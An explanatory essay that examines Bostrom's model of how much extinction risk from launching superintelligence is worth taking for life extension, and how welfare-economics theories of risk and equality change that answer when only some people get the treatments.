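# Unequal access to AI-enabled life extension and wealth among people now living

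## Why might people now living gain from accepting a risk of extinction?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including medical research. Some researchers expect that people would lose control of such a system and that it would kill everyone. It could also develop cures for most diseases and treatments for ageing. People now living, meaning everyone alive when the decision about AI is made, therefore face a gamble between an early death and a far longer and richer life.

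Arguments for accepting the risk usually assume that everyone alive would win or lose together. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out that case in detail. But the real outcome could be less uniform. Treatments might reach only the people who can pay for them, a few owners might keep most of the new wealth, and a disaster might kill some people and spare others.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

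Bostrom wrote partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Other critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks that comparison leaves out the danger people are already in, and he instead compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation itself carries a much higher risk of death, but success brings many years in better health. A patient who considered only the danger of the operation would be ignoring the disease. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

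The argument counts only people who already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, while an impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might be born later. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation.

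In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, he wrote that he would not necessarily endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. Leaving out future generations changes the results a good deal. One reader there re-ran a version of the model in which AI starts with a 20% risk of killing everyone and safety research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Purely self-interested people would launch after 8 months, while people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years.

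### The go/no-go model

The simplest model in the paper has two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Bostrom compares the average number of years people can expect to live under each.

Without superintelligence, he puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years. This is the rounded difference between world life expectancy at birth, roughly 73 years, and the median age, a little over 30.

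For the other option, he starts from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. Most of those deaths have external causes such as accidents. He then supposes that rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk at about that level as they age. If the chance of dying is the same every year, the number of years people live on average from then on is one divided by that chance. A rate of 0.07% gives 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, and the two ends of the range give 2,000 and 1,250. At the 0.07% rate, half of the people would die within about 970 years, while a few would live for many thousands.

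Now let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 50% risk of extinction the average person could still expect 700 years, and at 90% the figure is 140. At 98% it drops to 28, and going without superintelligence becomes the better bet.

The acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which taking a gamble still beats forgoing it on a stated measure, here average life expectancy. When a reader took the model to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading. He meant only that, under the given assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk up to that level.

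A longer life might also be a better one. The general version of the model gives each year a quality weight, *q*₀ before superintelligence and *q*₁ after it, and writes *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the yearly death rates before and after. Since life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, the value of going without is *q*₀/*m*₀ and the value of success is *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is the better option if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

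With equal quality weights, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the formula again gives 97%. Bostrom also considers a much smaller success, in which medicine has little effect on ageing and life expectancy rises only from 40 years to 60.

| Life expectancy after success | Acceptable risk if life is equally good | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
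| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The figure of 1,400 years is an illustration, and Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". On a podcast in November 2026, he called a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years a fairly conservative lower bound. Neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that people could live so long, as IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* pointed out. Raising the figure to a million years would lift the acceptable risk only from 97.1% to just under 100%. Lowering it matters much more, as the second row of the table shows.

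The acceptable risk also depends on how much people value distant years. The basic model gives the year 3300 the same weight as next year. If people instead discount future years at 3% annually, the paper's medium rate, 40 years of life expectancy have a present value of about 18 years, and 1,400 years have a present value of about 33. The acceptable risk then falls to roughly 44%, or 72% if life after success is twice as good.

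Most of the paper is about another option, waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the treatments arrive, so a longer wait means more deaths. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk has dropped to about 19%. Discounting at 3% lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. Doubling the quality of life after success then shortens it to 6.7, and assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before raises it to 8.4. Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", summarises the result of more elaborate versions, which favour a short pause once a system is ready but before its full deployment, because researchers can then study the actual system.

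### Prospects and outcomes

There are two ways to judge a gamble of this kind, and they can disagree.

To evaluate a choice ex ante is to judge it by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If two patients toss a fair coin for the only dose of a medicine, each has a 50% chance of living, so they are equally well off ex ante.

Ex post evaluation means judging a choice by the distributions of good and bad outcomes that could result. If a coin toss decides which of two patients is saved, one will live and the other will die whichever way it lands, so the outcome is certain to be unequal.

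An ex ante improvement is a choice that raises every person's expected well-being. For example, giving everyone a vaccine that kills one person in a million is an ex ante improvement if each person would otherwise face a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from the disease. The ex ante Pareto principle is the view that we should prefer such choices.

A risk is perfectly correlated when everyone exposed to it wins or loses together. Passengers on the same aeroplane face something close to this in the risk of a crash that nobody could survive.

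Bostrom's gamble has both features as long as everyone gets the treatments. It is perfectly correlated because *x* is the chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone's death rate falls to the same low level. (A footnote allows for a catastrophe that kills only a fraction of humanity.) It is also an ex ante improvement over a very wide range of risks. The 40 years are an average over people of different ages, but age makes little difference when the prize is 1,400 years. Launching raises the life expectancy of a child with 80 years left at any risk below about 94%, and that of somebody with 10 years left at any risk below about 99%.

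When everyone shares the same fate, no survivor is left behind while others prosper, so much of the usual conflict between fair chances and fair results disappears. Bostrom described this conflict in a reply to a reader who had imagined killing a random part of the population so that the rest could live longer. He observed that a lottery would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some egalitarians object to the unequal outcomes even when they have no complaint about the chances.

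### One average for everybody

The model assumes that everyone benefits from success, because it applies the same subsequent death rate, *m*₁, to everyone. The 1,400 years are therefore both humanity's average life expectancy and each person's own, so the argument doesn't need to distinguish between them. In a 2026 interview with *Wired*, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Bostrom described his question as what would be best for "you and me and our families and the people in Bangladesh", and answered that "our life expectancy" would go up.

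Average life expectancy can rise without most people living longer. If success adds 20 years to every life, the average rises from 40 years to 60, and the acceptable risk is 33%. If instead one person in 68 gets the full 1,400 years and the other 67 gain nothing, the average is still 60 and the formula still gives 33%, but nearly everyone has accepted a one-in-three risk of death for no benefit.

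The paper's section on distribution concerns timing. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favor launching sooner. That argument also depends on the treatments reaching them. At the end of the section, he notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than other people, and that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he places these questions outside the scope of the paper. The later models add discounting and diminishing returns to longer life, but none of them allows mortality to fall for some people and not others.

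Bostrom also denies that the analysis supports any particular policy on its own. Nobody fully controls the timing of superintelligence, and attempts to influence it have side effects. A badly designed pause, for example, could push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent by default. Jack Clark (2026) nevertheless summarised the argument in *Import AI 445*, his newsletter on AI research, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". When a LessWrong reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a loose case for acceleration, Bostrom called the prediction plausible.

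In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions he invites readers to draw. He also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his doubt is a fair reminder that people may not agree to a gamble just because it raises their life expectancy.

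The plainest challenge to the assumption of universal benefit came from another LessWrong reader, with the username smith-sfu-ca, who asked in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* why anyone should expect everybody to get a longer life. The comment lists several obstacles:

- differential access to the medical advances that follow superintelligence
- capture of life-extension technologies by elites
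- exclusion of whole countries, for national or geopolitical reasons
- division of longevity by class
- slow diffusion of treatments
- the political economy of distribution in general

The reader gives an example in which only the world's billionaires, about 3,000 people, live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005 (the reader's comment has an extra zero), and the reader asks whether people would still want to risk everything for that.

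The billionaire case is extreme, and the comment gives no evidence on how likely any of the obstacles is. Some obstacles are also less serious than others, since a person facing slow diffusion might still live until the treatment arrives, while a person permanently excluded would never get it. But the objection is right that the 97% depends on people getting the treatment. Someone who never gets it, and gains nothing else from superintelligence, has the same 40 years to live even if the launch succeeds. Launching therefore gives that person (1 − *x*) × 40 years, which is less than 40 at any risk above zero.

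## Why does it matter whether everyone shares the same fate?

In Bostrom's version of the gamble, either everyone gains or everyone dies, so nobody gains while someone else loses. If only some people get the treatment, those who never get it can object that others gained while they lost. Somebody then has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, and good prospects for everyone beforehand may not be enough to justify the gamble.

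Economists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly without AI in mind. They disagree largely about whether the ex ante Pareto principle still holds when a risk leaves people unequal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's utilities. His argument relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

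Harsanyi assumed that individual preferences and judgements about the good of society both follow this theory, and that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society should be too. From these assumptions he derived that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Replacing the indifference condition with the full ex ante Pareto principle makes every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. Under another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of a good result under either plan, so the ex ante Pareto principle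 makes the plans equally good. Writing *V* for the social value of an outcome, expected utility theory then gives

½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only).

If we set *V*(neither) at zero, *V*(both) equals *V*(Ann only) plus *V*(Bob only), so social value is a sum. But the derivation reaches this result by treating a shared fate and opposite fates as equally good. Anyone who thinks it matters whether people win and lose together has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

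Harsanyi's theorem leaves some room for concern about the worse off because, as Amartya Sen pointed out, utility need not be proportional to well-being. If utility rises more slowly as well-being increases, the sum of utilities gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which is the prioritarian view. But the same curve also describes how cautious people should be about risks to their own well-being, so on Harsanyi's assumptions society can't be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

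### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) objected to applying expected utility theory to society. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It could give the good directly to one of them or toss a coin. If it makes no difference to society which of them has the good, expected utility theory implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving it directly. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

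Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, developed a theory that agrees with his view. They kept the Pareto principle and applied expected utility theory to individuals but not to society. In a simple version of their formula, a policy's score is the square of people's average expected utility, minus a penalty proportional to the variance in expected utility across people. If having the good is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the average is ½ under either procedure. The variance is zero for the coin toss and ¼ for the direct award, so the coin toss scores higher.

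Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nature has already held a "great biological lottery", and he asked why a bureaucratic one should be fairer. It is also unclear when the government should stop tossing the coin, since its reason for the first toss seems to be a reason for another. Epstein and Segal answer that the two people no longer have equal claims after the first toss, because the loser has had a chance and a government that ignored the result would not be respecting its own procedure.

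Diamond's objection is about chances, and it doesn't settle how to judge the unequal result that follows under either procedure.

### Three approaches and their defects

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, compares three ways of judging risks to a whole population, and finds a serious defect in each.

Utilitarians add up everyone's expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem supports this approach, which satisfies both expected utility theory and the ex ante Pareto principle. Its defect is that it ignores how utility is distributed. A total of 100 counts the same whether two people have 50 each or one of them has all 100.

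Ex ante egalitarians, including Diamond, care about inequality in people's expected utilities. They can therefore approve of a choice that they would condemn in every outcome it could lead to. Fleurbaey illustrates this with a change in the climate that would either help the high latitudes and hurt the low latitudes, or do the reverse. In both cases, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than today's. To add some numbers, suppose every region now has a well-being of 10, and the change would raise half the regions to 16 and lower the others to 4. If each region is equally likely to gain or lose, each region's expected well-being is still 10. An ex ante egalitarian therefore judges the change harmless, but would call either result a disaster.

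Ex post egalitarians look at the distribution in each possible outcome. They usually apply a function φ to each person's well-being that rises more and more slowly, so gains count for more when well-being is low. Then they add up the results and take the expected value. This method avoids the problem with the climate, but it makes society too cautious even when a risk creates no inequality.

Bostrom's gamble shows how large this effect can be. Let remaining years of life stand for well-being, and let φ be the square root. Launching is then better if

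(1 − *x*) × √1,400 > √40,

which holds when *x* is below about 83%. The acceptable risk on the original calculation was 97%. A concern for equality has lowered it by 14 percentage points, although nobody could end up worse off than anybody else. If people dislike gambling with their years, that dislike belongs in the measure of their own well-being, and the method would add further caution on top of it. Fleurbaey regards this as unjustified paternalism.

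### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey looks for a criterion without any of these defects. He starts from a few conditions that he thinks are hard to reject:

- **Dominance.** If an option's result is at least as good as another's in every possible outcome, the option is at least as good overall. A strict version says the same with "better" in both places, and the theorem needs only one of the two.
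- **Pareto for equal risk.** A risk is equal if everyone is equally well off in every possible outcome. Between two options of this kind, the one that gives everyone higher expected well-being is better.
- **Pareto for no risk.** If the results of two options are certain, and everyone is better off under one of them, that option is better.

The condition about equal risk is much weaker than the ex ante Pareto principle because it requires us to follow people's expectations only where the population resembles a single person taking a gamble. Some people object even to this because they put avoiding large disasters above almost everything else. Fleurbaey suspects their real worry is later generations, whom his model already counts as part of the population if they are relevant.

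The proof replaces unequal outcomes with equal ones. An outcome's equally distributed equivalent is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. Pareto for no risk guarantees that every distribution has exactly one such level, at least if the ranking has no sudden jumps. Replacing each possible outcome of an option with its equivalent produces a new option that, by dominance, is exactly as good as the original. The new option is an equal risk, so Pareto for equal risk ranks it by its expected value. The original option has the same ranking, so the best option is the one whose equally distributed equivalent is highest on average.

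A common formula for this average is

∑ₛ πₛ × φ⁻¹[(1/*n*) ∑ᵢ φ(*u*ᵢₛ)].

Here *s* is a possible outcome, πₛ is its probability, and *u*ᵢₛ is the well-being of person *i*, one of *n* people, in that outcome. As before, the function φ gives extra weight to those who have less. The formula now also uses φ⁻¹, which reverses φ to turn the average back into a level of well-being. Suppose φ is the square root. If two people have 4 and 0, the average of their square roots is 1, and squaring that gives 1, so the distribution is as good as one in which both have 1. If both have 4, the formula gives 4, and inequality aversion has no effect.

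The theorem doesn't require this formula. A plain average also satisfies the conditions, so utilitarians can accept them too. The conditions rule out the ex ante egalitarian approach and the usual ex post method.

Fleurbaey compares several gambles in which Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of 2. The table shows scores for some of them, with the square root as φ. Scores can be compared only within a row.

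| Approach | Both have 2 for certain | One has 4 and the other 0 | Both have 4 or both have 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Usual ex post method | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last criterion distinguishes between opposite fates and a shared one. Fleurbaey explains the difference by what we know in advance. If Ann and Bob have opposite fates, we already know that one of them will have 4 and the other 0, but not which. If they share a fate, we don't know what the distribution will be, so it makes sense to rely on their expectations.

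### Two children and two medicines

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But routine screening would have greatly helped some women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) uses this decision to introduce a simpler case.

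Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, have excellent sight but will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8), able to read newsprint only with difficulty. The second would let one child keep his excellent sight (a utility of 1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child has an even chance of being the one who keeps his excellent sight.

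The riskier medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so it is an ex ante improvement on the equal one. The table also includes a variant in which all the children get the same result.

| Medicine | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Expected utility for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky, opposite results | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |
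| Risky, same result | Adam 1, Bill 1 | Adam 0.65, Bill 0.65 | 0.825 |

Teresa could tell each boy that she chose the riskier medicine for his sake, as a guardian with the same information would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that she should care about what is actually good for the boys, and that an ideal guardian would know how the medicine will turn out. If each boy had such a guardian, the two guardians would disagree, because the riskier medicine would be bad for one of the boys.

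Teresa can't consult such guardians, but she can work out what she would do if they advised her. If she learned that outcome 1 was coming, she would know that the riskier medicine would preserve Adam's sight but leave Bill worse off. Because she gives extra weight to the worse off, she would choose the equal medicine. If she learned that outcome 2 was coming, she would make the same choice for Adam's sake. So with full information, she would choose the equal medicine in either case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational for her to choose anything else now. Their principle is that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible outcome, you should rank them that way before you know the outcome.

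The argument depends on how much weight Teresa gives to the worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she would rightly prefer two children at 0.8 to one at 1 and one at 0.65, and this assumption is stronger than it looks. If we take these utilities at face value and use the square root for φ, the unequal result is equivalent to about 0.816 for each child, which is better than 0.8. Reversing the ranking requires a more strongly egalitarian function, such as φ(*u*) = −1/*u*, which gives an equivalent of about 0.788. Someone with a milder concern for equality can accept the principle about full information and still choose the riskier medicine.

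Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explicitly exempt perfectly correlated outcomes from their principle. When both children are sure to have the same result, Teresa would choose the riskier medicine if she knew outcome 1 was coming, but the equal medicine if she knew it was outcome 2. Since her fully informed choice would depend on the outcome, the principle does not favour either medicine. She can therefore go by the children's expectations, which favour the riskier one.

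In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) also give a positive reason for treating a shared gamble differently. They describe a child, Albert, whose sight might either improve or get worse. A stranger who leaves him exposed to both possibilities can say that the chance of a gain was worth the risk to him, since both possible futures are his. The stranger can't say this if Albert faces only the risk and another child has only the chance of a gain. They extend this reasoning to gambles that leave everyone equally well off, because each person's possible loss again comes with a possible gain of their own.

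Bostrom's gamble falls under the exemption if everyone gets the treatments and is otherwise equally well off. In that case, utilitarians and Fleurbaey agree that whether to take the gamble should depend on people's expectations.

Unequal access to life extension is a less clear case than the two medicines. Suppose that success gives some people 1,400 years and leaves the others with the 40 they would have had anyway. A fully informed evaluator would probably launch if they knew that success was coming, since nobody would be worse off, but not if they knew that extinction was coming. The principle about full information therefore doesn't settle this case either. It would rule out the launch only if unequal success were itself worse than having no superintelligence, perhaps because the owners of the technology impoverished everyone else. Otherwise, inequality makes success less valuable and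 so reduces the risk worth taking for it.

### Defences of the ex ante Pareto principle

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the ex ante Pareto principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that moral evaluation should depend only on what is good for individuals. Suppose a coin toss will decide Ann's and Bob's fates, and each is indifferent between sharing the other's fate and having the opposite one. It's hard to say for whose sake we should prefer the shared fate. Fleurbaey answers that they are indifferent because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, at most one of them would welcome a gamble that must produce a loser.

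Harsanyi's other argument for the sum of utilities asks what a rational and sympathetic observer would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Such an observer would value the riskier medicine at 0.825 and choose it. But the observer would make the same choice if Teresa knew from the start that Adam would see perfectly and Bill would have the severe impairment. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find that unacceptable because Adam's gain does nothing to compensate Bill, though a committed utilitarian would accept it. Fleurbaey in effect follows Harsanyi's own advice to people who found the sum of utilities too inegalitarian, which was to give up his individualistic assumption rather than the rules of rational choice. Harsanyi thought, however, that this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns.

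An appeal to autonomy may be more persuasive. If Adam and Bill were adults who knew the odds, both would ask for the riskier medicine, and it would seem disrespectful for Teresa to refuse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that autonomy requires her to follow a preference based on incomplete information. They also point out that respect for autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicines belong to Teresa. They accept that she might have good reason to do as both men wished if the men had appointed her as their agent.

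The point about Teresa's rights doesn't carry over well to AI. She is offering help to people who would otherwise go blind, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that no one imposes harm in their simplified cases. A company that launched superintelligence would expose people to a risk of death, which gives them a much stronger claim to a say in the decision.

Some defenders of autonomy add that people who choose to take risks should live with the consequences. Fleurbaey thinks this argument supports the opposite conclusion, because people may be responsible for their attitude to risk, and therefore for the prospects they choose, but not for their luck. If an evaluation should ignore anything because people are responsible for it, it should ignore their expected utility.

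The most difficult objection to Fleurbaey's criterion comes from his own paper. Suppose Ann gambles on having 4 or 0 while Bob has 2 either way. With the square root as φ, the gamble scores about 1.71, compared with 2 if Ann also has 2 for certain. The criterion therefore ranks the gamble lower, even though it is a fair bet for Ann and makes no difference to Bob. The ranking can also change if Bob is much richer or poorer. In practice, the only people who face no risk at all are dead, and it would be odd if the well-being of past generations affected how much risk we should take.

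Fleurbaey considers extending Pareto for equal risk to cases where only part of the population shares a risk and everyone else faces none. He shows that this extension, together with dominance, leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities and so rules out any inequality aversion. He calls the result "a quite serious challenge". He replies in part that caring about the past may not be so odd, since many people would worry about a risk that could leave future generations worse off than their ancestors. He also thinks that leaving the dead out of the calculation would cause little inconsistency in practice. The problem is less pressing for a gamble that exposes everyone now living, since it leaves no living bystanders.

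Later work also supports utilitarians. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) considers populations whose size can vary, and derives expected utility theory for society from a dominance condition and other axioms. So whether Fleurbaey's appeal to dominance favours egalitarians depends on which other conditions we accept.

### A common fate without equality

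People can share a fate without facing an equal risk. Passengers on an aeroplane that lands safely still go home to different incomes and states of health. If everyone survived the arrival of superintelligence and received the same treatments, some would still be far richer than others. Even extinction would leave people unequal if we judge their lives as a whole, because a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old who died on the same day would have lived for very different lengths of time.

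Fleurbaey also considers risks that leave people unequal but never change their order, so if Ann is better off than Bob in one outcome, she is at least as well off as he is in every other. Some versions of his criterion still follow everyone's expectations in these cases. These versions rank people from worst off to best off in each outcome and give each position a fixed weight, with larger weights for lower positions.

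The version with φ doesn't always do so. Imagine a gamble with even odds that leaves a rich person at 100 and a poor person at 4 if it succeeds, and both at 1 if it fails. Their expected levels are 50.5 and 2.5. Without the gamble they would have 50 and 2.4 for certain, so both would accept it. But with the square root as φ, the gamble scores 18.5 and the certain option about 18.6, so the criterion rejects the gamble even though the two people win and lose together.

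This can't happen with the square root if failure leaves everyone at zero and the alternative to gambling is certain. Any gamble that raises everyone's expected well-being is then worth taking by this criterion, however unequal the gains. So if well-being means the life people have left, differences in wealth alone need not defeat the case for risking extinction, provided everyone gains enough.

People also differ in their attitudes to risk. Two people who could both expect 1,400 years might disagree about whether that is worth a 50% chance of dying now. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove that, even without considering inequality, no way of comparing how well off people are can satisfy dominance, respect each person's preferences between gambles, and ignore attitudes to risk when no risk is present. If an attitude to risk makes no difference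 to how well off someone is in any final outcome, dominance implies that it makes no difference beforehand either. A single figure for the acceptable risk therefore conceals some disagreement, even among people who would live or die together.

Unequal access is a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument than these differences. If we know who will go without treatment, launching lowers their life expectancy, so it is not an ex ante improvement. If chance decides who gets treatment, launching can raise everyone's life expectancy. But the ranking of people from worst off to best off then changes from one outcome to another, and even the rank-based versions of Fleurbaey's criterion may reject a gamble that improves everyone's prospects.

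## How much risk is worth taking if only some people get longer lives?

In Bostrom's go/no-go model, everyone gets 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. Suppose instead that each person then has only some chance of receiving life extension, called the access probability, *a*. People who miss out keep the 40 years they could have expected anyway, and everyone still dies if the launch fails.

After a successful launch, a person's life expectancy is then

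1,400*a* + 40(1 − *a*) = 40 + 1,360*a*.

Launching is better than never launching if (1 − *x*) × (40 + 1,360*a*) is more than 40, so for someone who counts all years equally, the acceptable risk is

1 − 40/(40 + 1,360*a*).

When access is certain, the acceptable risk is 97%. A person with a 10% chance of access can expect 176 years if the launch succeeds, and the acceptable risk falls to 77%. With a 1% chance of access it is 25%, and with no chance it is zero.

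The acceptable risk falls slowly at first as access narrows. Halving everyone's chance of access from 100% to 50% lowers it by less than three percentage points, because 720 years is still much more than 40. When the chance of access is below about 1%, the acceptable risk is roughly proportional to it. In smith-sfu-ca's example on LessWrong, only 3,000 people get the treatment. If a worldwide lottery assigned those places, each person's life expectancy after success would rise by about four and a half hours, and the acceptable risk would be about one in 78,000.

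On this measure, a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking if everyone has at least a 0.33% chance of treatment. A 50% risk requires a chance of about 3%, and a 90% risk about 26%. So Bostrom's argument can hold even if treatment is quite scarce, provided that everyone really has a chance of getting it and that success is as valuable as he supposes. If treatment raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the acceptable risk is 33% if everyone is sure to get it, but under 5% if each person has a 10% chance and about 0.5% if each has a 1% chance.

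### Late treatment and other benefits

Getting the treatment late is much better than never getting it. In the model, the death rate before treatment is 1/40 a year, so a person's chance of surviving until the treatment reaches them *T* years after launch is *e* to the power −*T*/40. This chance replaces *a* in the formula. A delay of 20 years is equivalent to an access probability of 61%, and the acceptable risk is still 95%. A delay of 50 years is equivalent to an access probability of 29%, and the acceptable risk is 91%.

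These results are too optimistic for older people. The model uses the same death rate at every age, but hardly any 60-year-old will live for another 50 years, so a long delay in access would effectively exclude people that age.

People who never get the treatment might benefit in other ways. If success made their remaining 40 years twice as good, they could accept a risk of up to 50%. If it made those years only 10% better, the limit would be about 9%.

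How much risk of death people should accept for extra wealth depends on how quickly wealth becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which explosive growth from AI is worth an existential risk only if people expect large gains in life expectancy or their utility is close to logarithmic, which means that each doubling of consumption adds about as much well-being as the last. If the value of extra wealth falls faster than that, people who would get richer but not live longer have little reason to accept the risk. The calculations below leave out the benefits of extra wealth, except where they mention a better quality of life.

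### When extra years are worth less

Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone who counts all years equally would be indifferent between taking this bet and refusing it. He allows for people's caution by assuming that the value of a life rises more slowly than its length. His medium setting for risk aversion, 0.26, makes value proportional to the amount of life raised to the power 0.74.

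If we apply that exponent to plain years, 1,400 years are worth about 13.9 times as much as 40, and not 35 times as much. The acceptable risk becomes

1 − 1/(1 + 12.9*a*).

This gives an acceptable risk of 93% when access is certain, 56% at a 10% chance of access and 11% at a 1% chance. The health economics studies that Bostrom draws on support exponents between about 0.65 and 0.85. Over that range, the acceptable risk for someone with a 10% chance of access runs from 48% to 66%.

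The calculation simplifies his model, which applies the exponent to years already adjusted for quality and discounted over time. Suppose people discount the future at 3% a year and the treatment also makes life twice as good. The 40 years then have a present value of about 18, and the 1,400 better years about 65. With the same exponent, the acceptable risk is 61% if access is certain, 14% if the chance of access is 10%, and 1.5% if it is 1%. Scarcity weakens the argument more here than in the simpler calculation because the gain from treatment is smaller to begin with.

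### A lottery and a list

So far, *a* could be either everyone's chance of treatment or the share of people who get it, because both give the same average, but which one it is matters greatly to the people concerned.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% and there is only enough treatment for a tenth of the population. If everyone has the same chance of getting it, each person's life expectancy rises from 40 years to about 158, so the launch improves everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be treated.

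Now suppose that everyone already knows who will be treated. The 10% who will be treated can expect 1,260 years. The other 90% can expect 36, because they face the same risk of extinction and gain nothing from success. Average life expectancy still rises by about 118 years, but the untreated 90% each lose 4 expected years.

| | Life expectancy without launch | With launch, equal chances | With launch, on the list | With launch, not on the list |
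|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 40 | 158 | 1,260 | 36 |
| Acceptable risk | – | 77% | 97% | 0% |

A utilitarian who counts all years equally would approve of both launches. In a group of ten people, one gains 1,220 years and the other nine lose a total of 36 years. But years of life are hard to share, so the person who gains can't easily compensate the rest.

The 77% figure is misleading when only people on a list get longer lives, because they would accept a higher risk and everyone else would accept none. At a risk of just under 77%, average life expectancy would still be slightly above 40 years, but the excluded majority could expect only about 9.

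Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. If people voted only on their own life expectancy, they would unanimously approve the lottery at a 10% risk and reject the list by nine votes to one. Real voters would have other concerns, including their families and future generations. Most would also fall between the two cases, since they know their income and nationality but not what the treatment will cost.

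### Adding a concern for equality

An average also does not reflect how unequal the result is. Fleurbaey's criterion accounts for this by valuing each outcome at its equally distributed equivalent. As before, remaining years of life stand for well-being, and φ is the square root.

If a tenth of the population gets 1,400 years and the rest have 40, the average of the square roots is

0.1 × √1,400 + 0.9 × √40 ≈ 9.43.

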